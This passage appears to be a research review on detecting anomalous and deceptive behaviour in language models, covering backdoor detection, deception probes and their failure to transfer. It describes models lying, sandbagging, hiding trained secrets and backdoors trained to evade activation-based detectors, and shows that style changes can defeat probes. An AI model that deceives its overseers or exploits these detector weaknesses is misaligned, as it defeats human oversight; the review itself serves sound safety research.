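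In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used the varied names to test many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked well across both models and all the tasks. The table gives the average and best AUROC for detectors that used only trusted data.

| Questions | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
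|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86.4% | 100.0% | 93.2% | 100.0% |
| Multiplication | 88.6% | 100.0% | 92.1% | 100.0% |
| City populations | 90.9% | 98.7% | 49.4% | 58.1% |
| Hemispheres | 80.4% | 95.2% | 52.4% | 58.3% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 48.8% | 76.0% | 52.8% | 74.1% |

Some of Llama's scores were poor because the detectors had little to find. On hemispheres, for example, Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob. But it did learn to do so on populations and sentiment, and detection was still poor.

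The detectors did about as well on questions where Bob's rule happens to give the right answer as on those where it doesn't. This is what mechanistic anomaly detection should do, because a right answer for a bad reason is still an anomaly. The result could also mean that the detectors were still responding to the kind of name in the prompt.

Harmless novelty was a problem in one set of science questions. By accident, the answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Even honest answers to the hard questions therefore looked different from the trusted ones, and the best detector for Mistral reached only 64.2%.

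AUROC can also hide this problem. If answers to hard questions all score higher than answers to easy ones, AUROC can stay high as long as Bob's answers score higher than Alice's. But a threshold that flags 5% of easy honest answers might then flag most of the hard honest ones. Mallen and colleagues note that this may make it difficult to choose a threshold.

Johnston and colleagues also tested detectors that used unlabelled test questions. The best of these averaged 93.6% on Mistral and 79.1% on Llama, compared with 85.2% and 76.2% for the best detectors that used only trusted data. Unlabelled data would help a developer who can tolerate some tampering while the detector improves, but not one who has to catch it the first time. EleutherAI adds that collecting untrusted cases may help less if each anomaly is of a new type, unlike in these tests, where Bob always followed the same rule.

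### Tracing outputs to trusted examples

A newer method uses trusted examples without comparing activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether small changes to a model's weights affect a new output in the same way as they affect trusted ones. If two outputs depend on the same internal process, a change that damages one should usually damage the other. The method has four steps:

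1. Make many slightly altered versions of the model, keeping each close to the original and reasonably accurate on trusted data.
2. Record each version's loss on the trusted examples and on the new input, treating the original model's answer as correct.
3. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example.
4. Average the correlations and flag the input if the average is low.

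Suppose three altered models have losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 on a trusted example. A new input with losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 has a correlation of 1 with that example, and one with losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 has a correlation of 0.

The main tests used planted backdoors, or trojans. Unlike Xu and colleagues' meta-classifier, the method was meant to detect individual outputs caused by a backdoor. The table gives AUROC for a small language model with three backdoors. The "best rival" is the best of four activation-based methods.

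| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best rival | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase in the prompt | 94.3% | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| User's biography describes a software engineer | 55.4% | 76.1% | 98.2% |
| Fixed phrase, with training to hide it from activation-based detectors | 66.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |

These results are much better than those of the quirky-model detectors, but backdoors may be easier to detect. Keenan and colleagues explain that a backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, so it tends to depend on changes to the weights that hardly affect normal outputs. The deceptive model that ARC describes would use much the same knowledge for honest and dishonest answers, so changes to the weights might affect both kinds of answer more similarly. Keenan and colleagues also report that the method separated the personas in quirky models, a task closer to ARC's case.

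The researchers trained the backdoor in the last row of the table to evade a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, so that row doesn't test this method against an attacker who knows about it. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on this model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors.

It also needs examples in which people trust the internal process as well as the answer. In a test on images, AUROC fell from 98.4% to 93.1% when 5% of the trusted set consisted of backdoored examples with the same trigger as the test images. Backdoored examples with a different trigger made almost no difference.

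### Staged tampering as auxiliary outliers

Outlier exposure would mean training a detector on varied examples of tampering that aren't meant to resemble the real tampering it must catch. Developers could plant the tampering (as with backdoors), simulate it in stories and programs, or allow it in simple tasks where someone can check afterwards what happened. None of these experiments directly compared training on varied staged tampering with training on trusted examples alone, so what follows is inferred from related results.

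The evidence-of-tampering probe is already close to outlier exposure, with failed tampering attempts as the auxiliary outliers. Its results are a reason for some optimism, since it was the best method on three of the four datasets without training on labelled examples of successful tampering. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could create more examples of partial tampering, or train a model to tamper in a safe environment.

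One of Johnston and colleagues' detectors shows why the choice of outliers matters. They trained a probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, then used it to detect Bob's answers. It averaged 64.2% on Mistral, far below the best detectors that used only trusted data. It scored 84.2% on hemispheres but 40.8% on addition, which is worse than guessing. A misconception and a faulty rule both produce false answers, but a network may arrive at them in different ways.

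Hendrycks and colleagues' results suggest that a detector would learn more from many ways of deceiving a camera than from many copies of one trick. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that training on a single subtle trick could be the most harmful choice, because known anomalies that were both close to normal data and of one kind most impaired the detection of other anomalies. Developers could limit this risk by also running a detector trained only on trusted data, though this would cause more false alarms.

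Staged cases should also resemble honest ones in every way except the tampering. If every staged story mentions hacking and no honest one does, the detector can learn to look for hacking, much as the quirky-model detector could look for the absence of Alice. Roger and colleagues guarded against this by including stories in which AI systems hack or forge documents to make real profits. It would be equally useful to include honest but unusual solutions, such as the clever new lock, among the normal examples.

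A detector can also use staged cases without assuming that all tampering resembles them. Keenan and colleagues suggest lowering a case's score if it correlates with known anomalies. For example, developers could score each case by its correlation with trusted examples minus half its correlation with staged tampering, and flag anything below 0.5. An honest case with correlations of 0.8 with trusted examples and 0.1 with staged tampering would score 0.75. A familiar trick with these correlations reversed would score −0.3, and a new trick with a correlation of 0.1 with both would score 0.05. The detector would flag both tricks, even though the new one doesn't resemble the staged cases. BGAD similarly uses known anomalies to adjust a boundary that it sets from normal data.

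To estimate how well such a detector transfers, developers would have to keep whole methods of tampering, such as every attack on the pressure plate, out of training and tuning. A good result on those methods still wouldn't cover tampering that leaves no trace in what the detector examines. If the model predicts the pictures without representing whether the diamond is there, its activations may contain nothing that separates a real diamond from a fake, however many fakes the developers stage.

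## Whether detectors trained on some kinds of deception catch others

Developers can get a language model to lie by telling it to. They can use thousands of these instructed lies to train a deception probe, which estimates from the model's internal activations whether it is being deceptive. But they worry most about lies a model might tell on its own to hide a goal that its developers never intended, and nobody has a confirmed collection of those. Instructed lies are therefore the known anomalies, and a model's own strategic lies are the unseen type.

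A new lie can differ from the training examples in its wording, the situation that led to it, or the kind of deception involved. On new wording, probes have ranged from nearly perfect to no better than guessing, depending on how researchers built them. Their results have been uneven in new situations and poor on several new kinds of deception.

### How to build a deception probe

The usual design comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, build on it and describe the steps:

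1. Take a simple statement of fact, such as one about the size of blue whales, and insert it as the model's reply in two conversations. One conversation tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one.
2. Record the activations at one layer of the model for each token of the reply (a token is a word or part of a word). Leave out the last five tokens, so that the recording stops before the statement turns out to be true or false.
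3. Train a linear classifier to tell from the activations which instruction the conversation contained.
4. Score a new reply by averaging over its tokens.

The model never chooses to lie during this training. The words of the reply are the same in both conversations, so the classifier can learn only how the instruction changes the model's processing of them.

If h is the average activation vector of a reply, the probe's estimate of the probability of deception is

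$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers, but suppose they have only two, and training gives w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A reply with h = (0.8, 0.3) then gives 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, which the formula turns into a probability of 69%.

Developers can use ordinary conversations to set an alarm's threshold, just as the nut plant could use good nuts. If 10 of 1,000 ordinary replies score above 90%, a threshold of 90% gives a false alarm rate of 1%, and the reply discussed earlier passes. That rate holds only for conversations like those used to set the threshold. Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe with the default instructions flagged many harmless replies in which the model was writing fiction.

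Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on instructed deception and tested it on situations that gave the model a reason to deceive. In one test, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. Another test involves sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC was above 96% on these tests.

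The original paper also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. With the code corrected, the share of deceptive replies caught fell to 73.2%. The probe is still useful for some purposes, but if 100 of a million replies were deceptive, it would catch about 73 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

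### New subjects and new styles

A detector trained on lies about one subject seems to catch lies about others. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies about science and history from honest answers. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template of the lies rather than anything about deception.

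Probes trained to detect deception can fail when the model's style of writing changes. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of language models. The probes detected instructed lies in neutral language with AUROCs of at least 99.8%. Kumar then had the models reply in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a child and a robot. In the largest model, the average AUROC fell to 48.5%, which is no better than guessing.

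According to Kumar, this happens because instructions to lie also cause small changes in style, which a probe trained on neutral replies learns to use as a shortcut. An instruction to talk like a pirate overrides those changes, especially in a large model that follows instructions well. The probe is like the camera that learns to look for the grey belt instead of faults in nuts.

Training on more styles helped. Kumar added pirate, formal, robotic and poetic replies to the training data and tested the probe on Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic ones. The average AUROC on these unseen styles was 98.3% in the largest model. Kumar presents this as a recovery from the collapse to 48.5%, but the paper's limitations section notes that the second experiment took activations from a different layer. At that layer, a probe trained only on neutral replies already scored 92.1% on the same styles.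 Training on the extra styles therefore added about six points, and the choice of layer may have mattered much more. Both layers gave nearly perfect results on neutral replies, so a developer testing only on those couldn't have known which layer to use.

### New situations

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared how well probes on Llama 3.1 70B transfer from instructed to spontaneous deception and the reverse. Some prompts instructed the model to deceive, and others only gave it an incentive to. A second language model labeled which replies to the incentive prompts were deceptive. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of deceptive replies the probe flags and the share of honest replies it accepts, so guessing gives 50%.

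| Deception in training | Deception in the test | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 98.1% | 93.4% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Developers mostly need the transfer in the last row, which worked fairly well. It was worse than transfer in the opposite direction, partly because spontaneous deception is harder to detect even for a probe trained on it. Compared with probes trained and tested on the same kind of deception, balanced accuracy was 4.4% lower in the last row and 2.0% lower in the opposite direction.

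The 91.8% may slightly overstate how well the detector transfers. Luikham got it by training on the last token of the prompt and testing on the tokens of the reply, which was the best combination for this transfer. A developer with no examples of spontaneous deception couldn't have compared combinations on it to find the best one. The two sets of prompts also had the same layout, with a scenario, a fact and a question about that fact.

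Results were more uneven in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 87.4% on one insider-trading test, 70.6% on another, and 60.6% on sandbagging. Probes trained on the same kind of data as each test reached 86.9% to 95.0%, so the activations contained a usable signal that the role-play probe missed.

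They tried to find that signal without using the test data:

1. Run principal component analysis on the activations from the role-play data. This finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Keep the top 100, called components.
2. For each component, have a language model read the eight replies that score highest on it and the eight that score lowest, then describe how they differ.
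3. Have the language model rate how likely that difference is to carry over to other situations.
4. Keep the components that receive the highest rating in two separate runs, and train the probe on those alone.

This left 19 components. AUROC rose from 70.6% to 88.1% on the harder insider-trading test, but only from 60.6% to 66.2% on sandbagging. When Yoo and Skapars instead used labelled test examples to choose the components, still training the probe on role-play, the scores rose to 92.9% and 83.2%. The language model's choices gave 78% of that improvement on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging, which is the dataset least like role-play and so the one where a developer would most need the method to work.

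The components that transferred were ones the original probe relied on less heavily. A developer who inspected that probe for its most important features would mostly have found features specific to role-play.

### New kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' scores, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

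They then wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The table gives average AUROC.

| Probe | Average over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Default honest and deceptive instructions | 68.9% |
| One probe for all datasets, chosen for its average performance on separate examples | 72.1% |
| Best of the probes for particular kinds of deception, chosen afterwards for each dataset | 79.7% |

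Using a better universal probe gained 3.2 points, and matching the probe to the dataset gained 10.8. Some of the larger gain is luck, because the researchers picked the highest of many scores on the test data. To check this, they chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, versus about 6% by chance, so much of the matching was real.

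Natarajan and colleagues also generated new test data for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matched probe beat the default one in 12 cases, but ranked among the top three in only eight. They conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception they fear and build probes for those. That makes sense for known threats but offers little protection against kinds of deception nobody has thought of.

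The default probe did worst on a set of questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they know. Its AUROC was 37.4%, and instructions about lying under pressure raised it to 69.7%. A score below 50% could be a sign of relative scoring bias, but confirming that would require comparing the probe with a detector trained only on honest replies.

Kumar found even lower scores when moving between kinds of deception. The table shows AUROC for the largest Gemma 3 model.

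| Training data | Tested on instructed false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | 100.0% | 46.0% | 14.7% |
| Role-play | 77.4% | 100.0% | 22.2% |
| MASK | 40.2% | 50.2% | 100.0% |

The probe that scored 14.7% would have scored 85.3% if Kumar had reversed its output, so that output was related to the lies in MASK. But a developer facing a new kind of deception wouldn't know to reverse the output.

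Probes transfer better between some kinds of falsehood than others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used statements that were true or false by definition, as matters of fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or in ethics. Probes trained on any one of these kinds transferred well to the others, but they scored only about 55% on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user.

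A probe trained on all the kinds of deception together, including sycophancy, did well on every one. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general direction exists and that training on a single kind fails to find it. The result does not show transfer to an unseen kind, because every kind in the test was also in training. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may still evade very broadly trained detectors.

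They could predict transfer almost perfectly from the geometry of the probes. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, and activations in the test data with covariance Σ, the similarity is

$$\frac{w_A^{T}\Sigma w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{T}\Sigma w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{T}\Sigma w_B}}$$

Suppose w_A is (1, 1) and w_B is (1, −1). These vectors are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. But if the first activation has a variance of 9, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the similarity is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The probes would give similar scores because most of the variation is in the first activation, to which both probes give the same weight. This similarity explained 98% of the variance in AUROC across pairs of datasets. However, calculating it requires w_B, the weights of a probe trained on the new kind of deception, so nobody can do so before examples of that deception exist.

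Transfer can also change when developers update a model. In Llama 70B, probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 74% on sycophancy before the model's training as a chat assistant and 62% afterwards.

### Lies that a model learned in training

In most of these tests, something in the conversation prompts the model to lie. A model with a hidden goal might instead have acquired its reasons to lie during training. Cooney and colleagues tried to reproduce this case by making 13 models that hold a secret and deny it. One believes that its user is female. When the user asks it to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it uses feminine endings, but when asked directly, it claims to have no information about the user's gender. It states the belief openly in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

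Three detectors that don't read the chain of thought had median balanced accuracies of 81% to 85% on the original models, which lied only when a prompt led them to. Two of these detectors, including a probe like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues', fell to about 50% on the models with secrets. The third, a new probe trained on conversations that include a follow-up question about lying, still did better than chance, at 65%.

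Another language model that read the chain of thought did best, at 82%. It had an advantage, though, because the researchers had confirmed each secret by finding it in the chain of thought. The detector would be much less useful on a model that left its reasons out of its chain of thought.

The same study found that detection of prompted lies improved with capability across 31 models. This doesn't show that trained lies would be easier to detect in larger models.

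### A trace of deceiving or a trace of the staging

The hopeful interpretation of these results is that deceptive replies share an internal trace that a probe could learn to find with better training. Luikham compared the directions that separate deceptive from honest replies in the instructed and spontaneous settings. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The directions in the two settings were therefore fairly similar.

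Luikham also changed the model's behaviour by adding such directions to its activations. On prompts that gave the model only an incentive, adding a direction from instructed fabrication raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100. This suggests that fabrication in the two settings shares causes as well as detectable signs. However, the directions for this experiment came from the last token of the prompt, where the cosine similarity between the two settings' directions was 0.05 or less at the layer Luikham used for detection. The directions that steer a model towards deception may therefore differ from those a probe detects in its replies.

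Yoo and Skapars provide some of the best evidence that detectors trained on some kinds of deception can catch others. With the components they selected, a probe trained only on role-play detected other deception. High scores from probes trained and tested on the same dataset are weaker evidence, because those probes may rely on cues specific to that dataset.

On a sceptical reading, probes mainly detect how researchers staged the deception. In Kumar's data, 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive may contain right answers that the model gave despite being told to lie. The largest model's probe still separated these from honest examples with an AUROC of 99.8%, compared with 100% for confirmed lies. It was evidently detecting the instruction, or some intention that came from it, rather than the lie. A model that lies for its own reasons has no such instruction in the conversation.

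von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the features that earlier probes had learned. They gave three models personas that reject known facts, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who believes the Sun circles the Earth. They then placed true and false answers after the same persona prompt, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the prompt. Many of the eight probes they tested failed.

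To find out why, they built three tests that separated truth from features that usually accompany it. In one, the model must work out 7 + 6 and answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the wrong one as "[11]", which follows it. A probe that has learned to detect disobedience will flag the correct answer. Another test made the false answer more likely than the true one, and the third made it match what the persona privately believed. Every earlier probe failed at least one test.

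The researchers then trained their own probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflict with instructions. It passed all three tests and did best overall. This is a good reason to vary training data so that lying is separated from the features that usually accompany it. But they designed the probe after learning which features had misled the other probes, so its success doesn't show how it would handle a misleading feature that nobody has identified.

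Different kinds of deception may well share a trace in the activations that ordinary training often misses. Some probes trained on instructed deception also catch spontaneous deception, which suggests that they detect more than the instructions. But the failures on MASK, sycophancy and trained secrets suggest that a simple probe doesn't reliably find a trace common to all deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an earlier benchmark, where detectors often failed on new types of lie, particularly when the conversation itself didn't reveal the lie.

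### The difficulty of labelling real deception

Some apparent failures may come from wrong labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. (Chughtai also worked on the original probe.)

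A misleading reply can be a learned habit with no intention behind it. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Watching what it does when the owner is sceptical would help show which. A language model trained to give wrong answers to one user, as the quirky models were for Bob, may also have learned only a habit.

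Role-play also makes it unclear whether a false statement counts as deception. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who guards a facility under the White House and must answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a description of its own rigid posture and calm expression, as if it were writing a story. An actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to deceive the audience, so a probe that fails to flag this reply may be right. The insider-trading test has the same problem, since the model plays a trading bot called Alpha. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' strong results on that test may therefore be weaker evidence about unprompted deception than they seem.

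A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, so Gemini may not have been lying. The same doubt applies to Ying and colleagues' sycophancy data. If a user claims to have a mathematics doctorate and says the answer is A, a model that switches to A may be flattering the user or may have changed its mind.

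Researchers have tried several ways around these problems. They can try to detect any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose, but they still have to establish what it believes. They can label deception from the chain of thought, but this misses deception that the model never puts into words. They can train a false belief into a model, but they have to check that the model actually adopted it. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that others had trained to keep secrets or deceive, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Studying behaviour outside the laboratory avoids some of the artificial staging but leaves more possible explanations for what a model does.

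Cooney and colleagues point out that testing lie detectors is circular. To show that a model is lying, researchers have to uncover its hidden belief by some other means, which is itself a form of lie detection. Their tests can therefore include only lies that someone can already expose. A detector could pass every test and still miss the lies that no current method exposes.

Smith and colleagues think that training probes on simple lies might turn out to be enough to catch strategic deception, but that nobody can yet test this. They think developers would need evidence that it works before taking a costly step like halting a model's deployment. Cooney and colleagues think that lie detectors may be useful alongside other checks, but that current ones can't support a claim such as "this model doesn't believe it has that goal" with 95% confidence. A model under pressure from a probe may also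 come to evade it, so good results on models that have never faced such pressure may not hold once they do.
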